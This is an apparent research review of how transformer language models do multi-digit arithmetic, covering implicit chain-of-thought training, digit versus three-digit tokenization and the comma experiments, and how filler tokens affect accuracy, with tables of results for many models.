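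Another possible explanation is that the models failed to track the length of the answer. To compute the last digit from 2 × 2, a model has to identify it as the units digit. In the 592 × 392 example, the most common output in the sixth place was the end of the number. Both worked examples in the prompt had five-digit answers, which may have led the models to stop early. Supplying the correct digits removes any errors from skipped or added digits.

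The small models that Qiu, Li and colleagues trained got the units digit right every time, even in the usual order and after a string of wrong digits, so earlier errors don't necessarily make the last digit wrong. Their answers always had ten places, including leading zeros, so the units digit was always in the tenth. A useful follow-up would give Llama 2 incorrect digits, but the correct number of them. This wouldn't provide evidence of refinement, but it could help separate the effect of length from that of errors. If the model's confidence rose as much as with correct digits, length would be the main problem, and if it stayed low, the models would seem to be reacting to the errors.

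### Training on steps that disappear

Written steps can help a model by providing intermediate results to learn from during training and a place to store those results when it answers. Implicit chain-of-thought training keeps only the first benefit.

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. One model learned to write out the steps, a second learned to predict the first model's activations from the question, and a third used those predictions to answer without writing out the steps. On five-digit multiplication, this system got 10% of answers right with a 12-layer network and 96% with a 24-layer one. They suggested the system might need enough layers to do the intermediate calculations.

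A simpler version, which Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) describe in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removes the written steps little by little. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed:

8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4

Training then drops the first 8, so the model has to start with 4 + 0 6 3. Next it drops the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until only the answer 8 0 4 remains. At each stage, the model has to do a little more work internally. Removing tokens abruptly made training unstable, so the researchers occasionally removed a few extra ones in advance and reset part of the training procedure after each removal.

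They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and compared three kinds of training:

| Digits in each factor | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out | Tokens in the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% | 46 |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% | 74 |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% | 148 |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 246 |

After training, the models in the first two columns of results both answer with one pass per digit and no written steps, so the number of passes can't explain why one gets 1% of five-digit products right and the other 95%. Twelve layers were also enough for five-digit numbers, although the 2023 results had seemed to suggest otherwise. With 11-digit numbers, the network couldn't learn to do all of the steps internally, but it still got more than 70% of the products right when it wrote out some of the steps.

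Written steps can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a task. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that training which gradually removes these steps can keep this advantage.

### Inside a model that multiplies

To find out what the successful models learn that the others don't, Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. They trained one with steps that were gradually removed and the other on questions and answers only. Both models had two layers with four attention heads each and wrote the answer's eight digits starting with the units. The model trained with steps got every test problem right, while the other got fewer than 1% right.

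The model with ordinary training soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. By then the training signal came only from those four digits, but their losses stopped falling. A 12-layer network had the same problem.

The researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer to see which input digits each model used. In the ordinary model, the middle digits of the answer didn't respond to some of the input digits they depend on, whereas in the successful model they did. Simple probes could also read the running total *r*ₖ much more accurately from the successful model's activations than from the ordinary model's.

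The successful model spreads the work over its two layers. In the first layer, each attention head typically looks at two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer collects the products it needs from those positions. For the hundreds digit, with the digits of 347 × 231 as an illustration, the main storage places are:

| Position in the text | Products stored there | With 347 × 231 |
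|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the second factor | *a*₂*b*₀ | 3×1 |
| Hundreds digit of the second factor | *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂ | 4×3 and 7×2 |
| Units digit of the answer | *a*₁*b*₀ and *a*₀*b*₁ | 4×1 and 7×3 |

The first three products make up the hundreds column, and the other two are needed for the carry. The model stores some products while it reads the question, before it writes anything. The position of an answer digit serves the same purpose by providing extra space for activations, whatever the digit is. Filler tokens might also allow this kind of parallel work.

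The network's design also limits how much one pass can build on another. The running total appears in the second and last layer, so no layer on a later pass can read it. Each pass has to recompute the total from the products stored in the first layer, and the written digit is the only information about the previous total that reaches the next pass.

The model may make some use of the written tens digit when it calculates the hundreds digit. Bai and colleagues found no clear sign that it retrieves the units product, *a*₀*b*₀, at this step. It wouldn't need to, because the carry from the units is at most 8, so the written tens digit and the tens products are enough to identify it. The second layer does read the position of the tens digit at this step. But the model's use of that digit is only an inference from the attention patterns, and the researchers suggest other ways the model could obtain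 *a*₀*b*₀.

### Adding a loss for the running total

If ordinary training fails because the model never learns the running total, teaching it the total directly should help. Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer model on questions and answers only, but attached a simple output to two of its second-layer attention heads. At each answer digit, this output had to predict *r*ₖ, and its errors counted towards the loss:

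loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted *r*ₖ − *r*ₖ)²

Here λ is the weight of the added part. The model got 99% of the test problems right without seeing a written step. It learned the digits from both ends inwards.

Two layers and eight passes were therefore enough for four-digit multiplication. The same network, with the same number of passes, didn't learn the method under ordinary training. For this task, the training signal made the difference, and the extra passes helped only if the model had learned to use them.

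The added loss doesn't show exactly why ordinary training fails. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning to connect distant digits, but the running total is also an easier target than its last digit. If the correct total is 31, an estimate of 29 has a small squared error, while predicting the last digit as 9 instead of 1 counts as fully wrong. The added loss rewards a rough sum of the products, which the model can then make more precise.

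In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication does not require distant connections. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, which a network with 321 parameters updates repeatedly. Each cell's update depends only on its neighbors. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in about 4,100 steps. The training supplied the correct result of every step, so this is another case where the network could learn from intermediate results. The grid also keeps all the unfinished totals from one step to the next, which the digits of an answer cannot do.

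*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for a class of idealized transformers, the length of the written reasoning for *N*-digit multiplication must grow at least roughly in proportion to *N*. An answer with up to 2*N* digits could meet that requirement, so its length is not the obstacle.

### Ordinary training that works

Models can also learn long multiplication from answers alone if the problems are in a suitable form. Bai and colleagues used a fairly small training set in which every factor had four digits. The GPT-2 Small model in the table above was pretrained on text and then trained on ten times as many problems, and it got 29% of four-digit products right from answers alone. GPT-2 Medium reached 76% in the 2023 study.

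Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) did much better in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 300,000 problems with factors of many lengths, so easy problems were common. They also tried padding numbers with zeros, for example writing 1001 as 01001, which keeps each column's digits in the same positions.

| Format of the problem | Four-digit factors | Five-digit factors |
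|---|---|---|
| Usual | 8% | 1% |
| Units first | 28% | 2% |
| Padded with zeros | 73% | 59% |
| Padded and units first | 100% | 100% |

Padding lets the model apply what it learns from easy problems to harder ones, because the same rule works for both. Writing the units first hardly helped with five-digit factors until the model could tell which column each digit belonged to. With both changes, a model trained on longer numbers, without partial products or running totals, was almost perfect up to 12 digits and got 84% of 15-digit products right.

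In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on four-digit multiplication with the digits in the usual order. Three models trained with a space token between digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of problems right, while a single model trained without spaces got 1%. The spaces appeared in both the question and the answer, so the experiment can't show whether they helped by improving alignment, giving the model extra room to compute or providing a separate position for predicting each digit. The successful models learned the middle digits last, and their remaining errors were almost always off by one.

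The researchers found the carry in the activations at the space before each digit. When they replaced the activations before the thousands digit with those from a problem with a different carry, the digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. These tests can't fully separate the carry from the running total, but they show that the model computes something very close to the column method.

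For two of the middle digits, the model first computed the carry at the space before the previously written digit, immediately to the left. The pass for the middle digit then retrieved the carry from there. Later passes can therefore build on earlier ones in multiplication, but here they got the intermediate result from stored activations because the written digits could not hold it.

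## One digit or three digits per token

Most deployed language models write numbers either one digit at a time or in chunks of up to three digits. A nine-digit answer takes nine forward passes with digit tokens and three with chunks. If the extra passes work like reasoning, digit tokens should make models better at arithmetic, and in most training experiments they do. But the two schemes differ in other ways too, including how the chunks of different numbers line up, which can change accuracy a great deal even when the number of passes stays the same.

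### Which models use which scheme

Older tokenizers had no fixed rule for splitting numbers. They built their vocabularies by repeatedly merging the most common neighboring characters in a large body of text, so GPT-3 could have a token for 710 but none for 711. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found similar gaps in Claude 2.1's vocabulary.

Developers have since adopted regular schemes, but they don't all use the same one. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describe the tokenizers of several recent models. The table combines their descriptions with others.

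| Models | Digits per token | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Mistral, Gemma 2 | 1 | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | Bie and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Reddy and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 | Up to 3 | Reddy and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | Bie and colleagues |
| OpenAI's open-weight models (gpt-oss) | Up to 3 | Dutulescu and colleagues |
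| OLMo 2 | Up to 3 | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 | Several | Inferred from Fu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several | Inferred from Reddy and colleagues |

The evidence for the last two rows is indirect. Fu and colleagues found patterns in the number tokens of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 that repeat every ten numbers, which is possible only if these models have tokens for multi-digit numbers. Anthropic has not published Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokenizer, but Reddy and colleagues counted 12 tokens for 922,436.38 + 4,359. The expression has 12 digits and four other symbols, so some tokens must hold more than one digit.

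These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may split numbers differently. Developers don't seem to be converging on one scheme. Google uses digit tokens in Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI uses chunks, and Meta switched from digits in Llama 2 to chunks in Llama 3. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose chunks to fit more numerical data into the same number of training tokens.

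### Adding commas

Tokenizers that use chunks normally start from the left, which can put digits with different place values in matching chunks. Commas in the usual places make the chunks start from the right instead:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

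When digits are grouped from the right, each chunk of the sum depends only on the two chunks above it and a carry, as in 302 + 529 = 831. When they are grouped from the left, the chunk 315 in the sum depends on the last digit of 830 and the first two digits of 208 in the first number, the corresponding digits of the second number, and a carry.

Singh and Strouse tested how the grouping of digits into tokens affects addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens, so they controlled the grouping by adding commas, which the tokenizer never combines with digits. They gave each model eight worked examples, then 90 sums in the same format, each adding two numbers of seven to nine digits. GPT-3.5 got 68 right (75.6%) without commas and 88 (97.8%) with them. GPT-4 improved from 76 to 89.

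Large numbers are often written with commas, so the models might have done better with commas only because the format was familiar. To check this, the researchers replaced the commas with spaces, periods, dollar signs or number signs, as in 8#302#080. GPT-3.5 did about as well with these as with commas, although few people write numbers that way.

### The control for extra computation

Commas also give the model more computation. In the example above, they add four tokens to the question and two to the answer, so the model writes the sum in five passes instead of three. Predicting a comma takes little computation, so the model could use that pass to work on the next chunk.

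Singh and Strouse tested this possibility in two ways. First, they added separators but still grouped the digits from the left, as in 830,208,0. These prompts had exactly as many tokens as the right-grouped ones. Second, they left the numbers unchanged and put one or two spaces on each side of the plus and equals signs. This increased the full prompt, including the eight worked examples, from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for right-grouped commas.

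Neither change restored the gain. Left-grouped separators often lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes "corrected" such numbers by adding zeros at the end.

The separators are the more relevant control because they also add passes between the digits of the answer, while the extra spaces mainly give the model more positions for parallel work before it answers. However, 830,208,0 is an odd way to write a number, and the confusion it causes could hide a small benefit from the extra passes. The two controls make it unlikely that extra computation explains the 22-point gain, but they don't rule out a smaller effect.

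A further experiment supports this. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 sums without commas and used the worked examples to get it to answer with commas. This gave the model the extra passes in its answer, but helped much less than having it first repeat the question with commas. With the repetition, it did nearly as well as when the original question had commas. Evidently, GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits when it wrote them out, but not internally while it calculated.

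### Where the chunks fail to line up

The errors also point to alignment. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 on a larger set of 1,300 sums, 100 for each possible combination of lengths from seven to nine digits. Without commas, the model made 56 errors on the 900 sums where the answer was as long as the longer of the two numbers, and 367 errors on the 400 where a final carry made the answer one digit longer. With commas, it made 25 errors across all 1,300, so the final carry can't have been the main difficulty.

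Of the 367 wrong answers to those 400 sums, 365 had the first three digits right but the fourth, which begins the second chunk, wrong. That digit was off by widely varying amounts, so missed carries, which would put it off by one, can't explain most of the errors. Accuracy also showed no clear relation to the number of carries in a sum.

Some kinds of misalignment caused little trouble. Of the 900 sums on which GPT-3.5 did well overall, 600 had numbers of different lengths, whose chunks don't line up when the grouping starts from the left. Even if all 56 errors occurred in those 600, GPT-3.5 still got more than 90% of them right. But it couldn't handle answers whose chunks lined up with neither number.

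Nearly all of the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of a chunk, where Llama-3-8B also had trouble with carries. A model that uses digit tokens faces this problem at every digit instead of every third one, so Singh and Strouse suggest that chunks, which need fewer passes, might make longer numbers easier to handle.

### Commas in later models

The effect of commas was large in the March 2023 version of GPT-4, smaller in the June version and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming poor alignment. The problem may persist, since GPT-5 is more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three.

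Reddy and colleagues tested commas again in a study of number formats, using 336 calculations with numbers of up to eight digits. For some models, commas left accuracy about the same or improved it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly when the numbers had separators. Gemini gives each digit its own token, so commas add tokens without improving alignment. If the extra tokens were what helped, its accuracy should have improved. This is weak evidence because the format itself may have confused the model.

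Reddy and colleagues suggest that splitting numbers into single digits contributed to Gemini's low scores, and they cite Kreitner and colleagues. But in the cited study, single digits scored higher than chunks on five of the six calculation tasks. Reddy and colleagues also ran a regression across writing systems and found that more tokens per digit went with lower accuracy. However, the regression left out Gemini, and rare scripts can need several tokens for a single digit, which is a different problem from using one token per digit instead of one per chunk.

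### Training with one, two or three digits per token

The comma experiment compares two ways of dividing numbers into chunks, so it can't show whether digits are better than chunks. To test that, Singh and Strouse propose a "gold experiment" that trains the same network on the same data with different number tokens. They point out that even this comparison can't be completely fair. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the chunk model trains on more problems, and if every model trains on the same problems, the digit model processes more tokens.

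Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, ran a version of this experiment on addition and multiplication, giving every model the same number of problems. They describe each scheme as a number base. A model works in base 10 with digit tokens and in base 1000 with three-digit chunks, where each chunk acts as a single "digit" from 0 to 999. They also tested base 100.

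The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models, in five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size from random weights and also fine-tuned versions pretrained on ordinary text. The training sets ranged from 8,192 to 524,288 problems, with numbers of up to ten digits. They grouped digits from the right, so the misalignment that affected GPT-3.5 could not put base 1000 at a disadvantage.

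Models trained from random weights needed fewer examples to reach the same performance with base 10 than with base 100 or base 1000. This advantage persisted in larger models, but it shrank with more data as the models approached perfect scores. In multiplication, too few answers were fully correct to compare the bases, so the researchers measured how closely each answer resembled the correct one. On this measure, the advantage of base 10 grew with more data.

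Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between the bases in addition, but base 10 stayed ahead in multiplication. The researchers had no budget for a full search of training settings, and some runs were unstable, so small differences between individual models may not be meaningful.

*Number Cookbook* describes a similar experiment, also with chunks grouped from the right, using models of 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters. The models learned to add whole numbers, add decimals and multiply whole numbers of up to eight digits. At 0.9 billion parameters, digit tokens worked best on all three tasks, and three-digit chunks did poorly. Chunks worked better in larger models, but still no better than digit tokens. Splitting numbers at random places during training helped models handle longer numbers than they had trained on, though not as much as digit tokens.

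An existing model can't easily switch to one digit per token to gain this advantage. *Number Cookbook* changed the tokenizer while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, and the model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, chunks did help with numbers slightly longer than those in training. The longest training numbers had ten digits and took four chunks, and numbers of 11 or 12 digits also fit in four. A fine-tuned base-1000 model got about 90% of sums right when it added an 11-digit number to one of up to eight digits, but none once a number needed a fifth chunk. Fine-tuned base-10 models tended to ignore digits beyond the tenth. Given 83186863480 + 3, one such model dropped the final 0 and answered 8318686351.

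### Frequency or extra passes

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of base 10 to how often each token appears. In 8,192 nine-digit answers, each digit would appear about 7,400 times, but each three-digit chunk only about 25 times.

A model that uses three-digit chunks also has more combinations to learn. There are 100 ways to pair two digits, but a million ways to pair two chunks. Even the largest training set contained at most about 1.6 million additions of two full chunks, so a typical pair would appear only once or twice. Unless the model learns which digits each chunk contains, it has to learn every pair separately.

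The multiplication results are harder to explain by token frequency alone. If rare tokens were the only problem, more data should have narrowed the gap, as it did in addition, but the gap widened. Even the largest training set may have been too small for base 1000, or the digit model may have benefited from the simpler calculation at each step or from its extra forward passes.

The fine-tuning results are some evidence against a large benefit from the extra passes. A base-10 model writes a ten-digit sum in ten passes and a base-1000 model in four, yet after fine-tuning they were similarly accurate at addition. This fits the frequency explanation, because Pythia had already learned many multi-digit tokens from ordinary text. But that earlier training also put base 10 at a disadvantage, which could have canceled out a benefit from the extra passes.

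Kreitner and colleagues trained a digit model and a chunk model on the same number of tokens, and the digit model still did much better on multiplication and division. This makes it less likely that digit models do better only because they process more tokens in training. However, the digit model also used more passes to answer, and individual digit tokens appeared far more often in the training data than individual chunk tokens.

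To separate the effect of token frequency from that of the number of passes, researchers could give each digit 300 interchangeable tokens, choose among them at random in the training problems, and accept any version of the correct digit in the answer. Each token would then be about as rare as a three-digit chunk, but a nine-digit answer would still take nine passes. If the model then needed as much training data as a base-1000 model, rare tokens would be enough to explain the difference. If it still learned from far fewer examples, the more likely explanations would be the extra passes or the simpler calculation in each one.

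## Extra forward passes that write no digits

Each digit a model writes gives later passes another position to compute at and a piece of the answer to read. Filler tokens, such as dots, come closest to separating these two effects because they add positions but carry no information about the problem. Several recent models multiply more accurately with filler before the answer, but the gains are uneven, and some don't seem to come from extra computation on the problem.

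### How a filler test works

In a typical test, the prompt contains a question such as "What is 4137 times 2856?", then the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, then the word "Answer:". The model has to give the product immediately. Researchers compare its accuracy on the same questions with and without the filler. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint about any of them.

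If the filler is part of the prompt, the network processes it together with the question in one pass. The model can also write the filler itself, one pass per token, but this doesn't make the computation deeper, because another dot gives the next pass no new information. A hundred passes that write dots therefore perform the same computation as a single pass over a hundred dots.

### What filler can add in theory

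Theorists describe what a transformer can compute by comparing it to a circuit of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a set number of their inputs are 1. A smaller class, AC⁰, allows only AND, OR and NOT gates.

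Transformers that answer immediately can't solve problems outside TC⁰, and adding filler tokens doesn't change this. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate a transformer together with its filler, as long as the number of filler tokens grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The extra tokens make the circuit larger but no deeper.

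*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with enough filler tokens, transformers with a fixed number of layers and slightly idealized attention can solve every problem in TC⁰. In the construction, each filler token stands for one way of choosing a few positions in the input. An input of length *n* needs about *n*² tokens to cover every pair of positions and about *n*³ to cover every triple.

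London and Kanade use a different construction, in which each filler token stands for a gate or a wire and two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. A network whose internal numbers have a fixed precision can compute only part of AC⁰ without filler, but all of it with filler. They also prove that, at this precision, for any number of layers, some deeper network can compute more, even if both get filler. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends such results to other types of attention and other network widths. A network needs more depth to compute functions outside TC⁰, and it can get that depth, for example, by running its layers repeatedly, as *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes.

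Some problems, such as tracking a long series of reshufflings, probably lie outside TC⁰. If they do, as is widely conjectured, no practical amount of filler will let a model with a fixed number of layers solve them at every input length.

To multiply two numbers, by contrast, a circuit can compute all the digit products at the same time, and threshold gates can then add them in a fixed number of steps, so multiplication belongs to TC⁰. Division is harder to do in parallel, but Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that it also belongs to TC⁰. Their 2014 *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"* withdrew part of a corollary, but not this theorem. An average is a sum followed by a division, so it belongs to TC⁰ too.

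Multiplying, dividing and averaging don't inevitably need more serial steps as the numbers get longer, so a model that fails at them in one pass must be failing for another reason. The network may be too small, or training may not have found the right weights. The theorems don't establish how many layers are enough, so six could still be too few for averaging 15-digit numbers.

Some problems that transformers can solve in theory are also hard for them to learn. Parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, belongs to TC⁰, but London and Kanade's two-layer transformers learned it only with filler. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that when each attention head reads only one position at a time, solving parity with dots alone takes a number of tokens that grows faster than any fixed power of the string's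 length, while written reasoning only has to grow in proportion to the length. This is compatible with London and Kanade's result because attention that averages over many positions can count 1s directly. But in an experiment with an actual transformer, the dots didn't help it learn parity for longer strings.

### Early models had to learn to use filler

The first tests on a large language model found no benefit from extra forward passes alone. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had produced for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests and fell slightly on some. By contrast, written reasoning had raised the model's accuracy on algebra word problems from 28% to 43%.

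Models could benefit from filler tokens if they were trained with them early enough. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a special pause token at random places in the training text but did not train the model to predict it. They then fine-tuned the model with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. A one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks, by as much as 18 points on questions about a passage of text but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on school-level math problems. Results were mixed when the researchers added pauses only during fine-tuning, and adding ordinary dots did not help a model trained without pauses.

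Pfau and colleagues showed that filler could let a model solve a task it otherwise failed, using a task they designed for the purpose. The model reads a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because the sums 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A model can use each filler dot to add up one pair and look for a third string that completes it. This suits parallel computation because no pair depends on the result of another.

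On lists of 12 strings, a four-layer transformer trained with filler dots before the answer solved every test problem, while one trained to answer immediately solved 66%, despite training for five times as many steps. But half of the first model's training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. In a similar experiment with 14 strings, models trained only on dots solved about 71%, no better than models without filler. In eight of nine attempts, models also didn't learn to use the dots from training on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

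*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Vennam, Valente and colleagues, 2024) reports that filler did little to help small transformers multiply. On two-digit problems, accuracy was 0% with direct answers, 7.3% with filler and 91.9% with written steps. On three-digit problems, it was 0.01% with filler and 66.3% with written steps. There are only about 8,000 two-digit problems, so a score of zero suggests that the direct-answer model trained badly. The experiment is better evidence for the value of written steps in training than for a limit on filler.

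### Gains without special training

More recent models can benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with overturning the earlier view in work published in 2025 and 2026. Greenblatt found gains from filler in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On questions that require chaining three facts, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question also helped some models.

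Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, extended this to two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and looked at what happened inside them. One task was to solve a short chain of equations, such as *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and then find 3*da* − 79. The model had to give the answer, 164, without writing down that *da* is 81.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
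|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |

The largest gains came on the equations, where each step needs the result of the one before. Filler can't increase the number of steps a model computes in sequence, so DeepSeek V3 must already have had enough layers for many of the problems it got wrong. The extra positions apparently made the same short sequence of steps more reliable.

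Brauer and colleagues found signs of this in the activations with the logit lens, a method that shows the token a layer's activations would produce if the network stopped there. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers caution that this visual comparison on one task doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms.

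To test whether the answer depended on these activations, they copied those at the filler positions from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer that matched the copied value rose from about 236th to about 15th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases, but gave the answer to the other problem in only 6%. The filler positions therefore held information that the model used, though not the whole calculation.

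*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler tokens raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 points, mostly in smaller models. For SmolLM, the best filler was a period on one test and a line break on the other. The gains might therefore reflect a weak model's sensitivity to prompt format as much as any extra computation.

### Four-digit multiplication in 13 models

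Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran the broadest test of arithmetic in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems in the no-reasoning setting. A second task had five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder of a division. Each prompt included ten worked examples. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens), which also appeared in the worked examples.

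| Model | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 97.0% | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 82.7% | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
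| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% | 72.8% | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.8% | 31.5% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% | 30.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 35.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained about ten points on both tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic. Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on multiplication because they already got nearly every problem right when they answered directly. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

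The asterisks mark models for which the researchers couldn't fully prevent reasoning. For the other models, they put the word "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so the model had to continue with a number. The interfaces for the marked models don't allow this, so the researchers instead discarded replies that contained reasoning. Models tend to reason on harder problems, so the remaining replies are mostly to easier ones.

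Reasoning in the filler can greatly inflate scores. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own filler without the fixed start, it reasoned in 61% of its replies to the nested problems and got 67% of the others right. With the fixed start, it got about 58% right. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90% of its replies, so its jump from 61.7% to 91.7% is weak evidence of filler's effect.

Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because companies that host them may run them with different settings. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through an outside service, but 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves. On nested arithmetic, it scored 18.9% through the service and 0.9% in their own run. Baherwani and colleagues therefore treat the table as evidence of how filler affects each model, not as a ranking of the models.

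### Wording and position

If filler helped only by adding positions, its wording wouldn't matter much. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler of about equal length, including number sequences, animal names, colors and dots. Almost all helped Claude Opus 4.5 to some extent. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well for DeepSeek V3, but scrambled sequences gave scores about ten points lower on one task.

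Qwen3.5-397B was far more sensitive to the filler. Run locally with ten examples, it gained 1.5 points with Fibonacci numbers, but animal and fruit names reduced its multiplication score from 90.6% to zero. The score fell because the model stopped following the required format and produced long replies instead of a number, not because it had lost the ability to multiply. Filler can evidently change how a model responds as well as how much it computes.

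Baherwani and colleagues separated these effects more directly in an experiment with Qwen3-235B. Without worked examples, counting as filler raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from something other than computation on the problem at those positions. The researchers suggest that filler may shift the model's attention or help by changing the position of the answer.

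Claude Opus 4.5 behaved differently in a related test, where repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its multiplication score by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised the score by only 1.6. As in the blocking experiment, the model has no access to the question at filler positions that come before it. Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler before the question. These results fit the idea that the models use filler positions to work on the problem, but moving the filler also changes its distance from the answer. Only the blocking experiment avoids this, by keeping the filler in the same place.

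Filler helps about equally whether the model reads it or writes it, as the theory predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication when the prompt supplied the filler and 82.0% when the model wrote it. Kimi K2.5 improved on the chain of equations from 31% to 46% with supplied filler, and from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 itself.

### A digit compared with a dot

The extra positions that digits provide are unlikely to explain a large advantage for digit-by-digit output. The product of two four-digit numbers has at most eight digits, so the last digit has only seven extra positions before it, and the first has none. Counting to 100 adds about 200 positions before the first digit. But 25 filler dots were enough to raise Kimi K2.5's score on the equations by about ten points, so a few extra positions could still bring a small gain.

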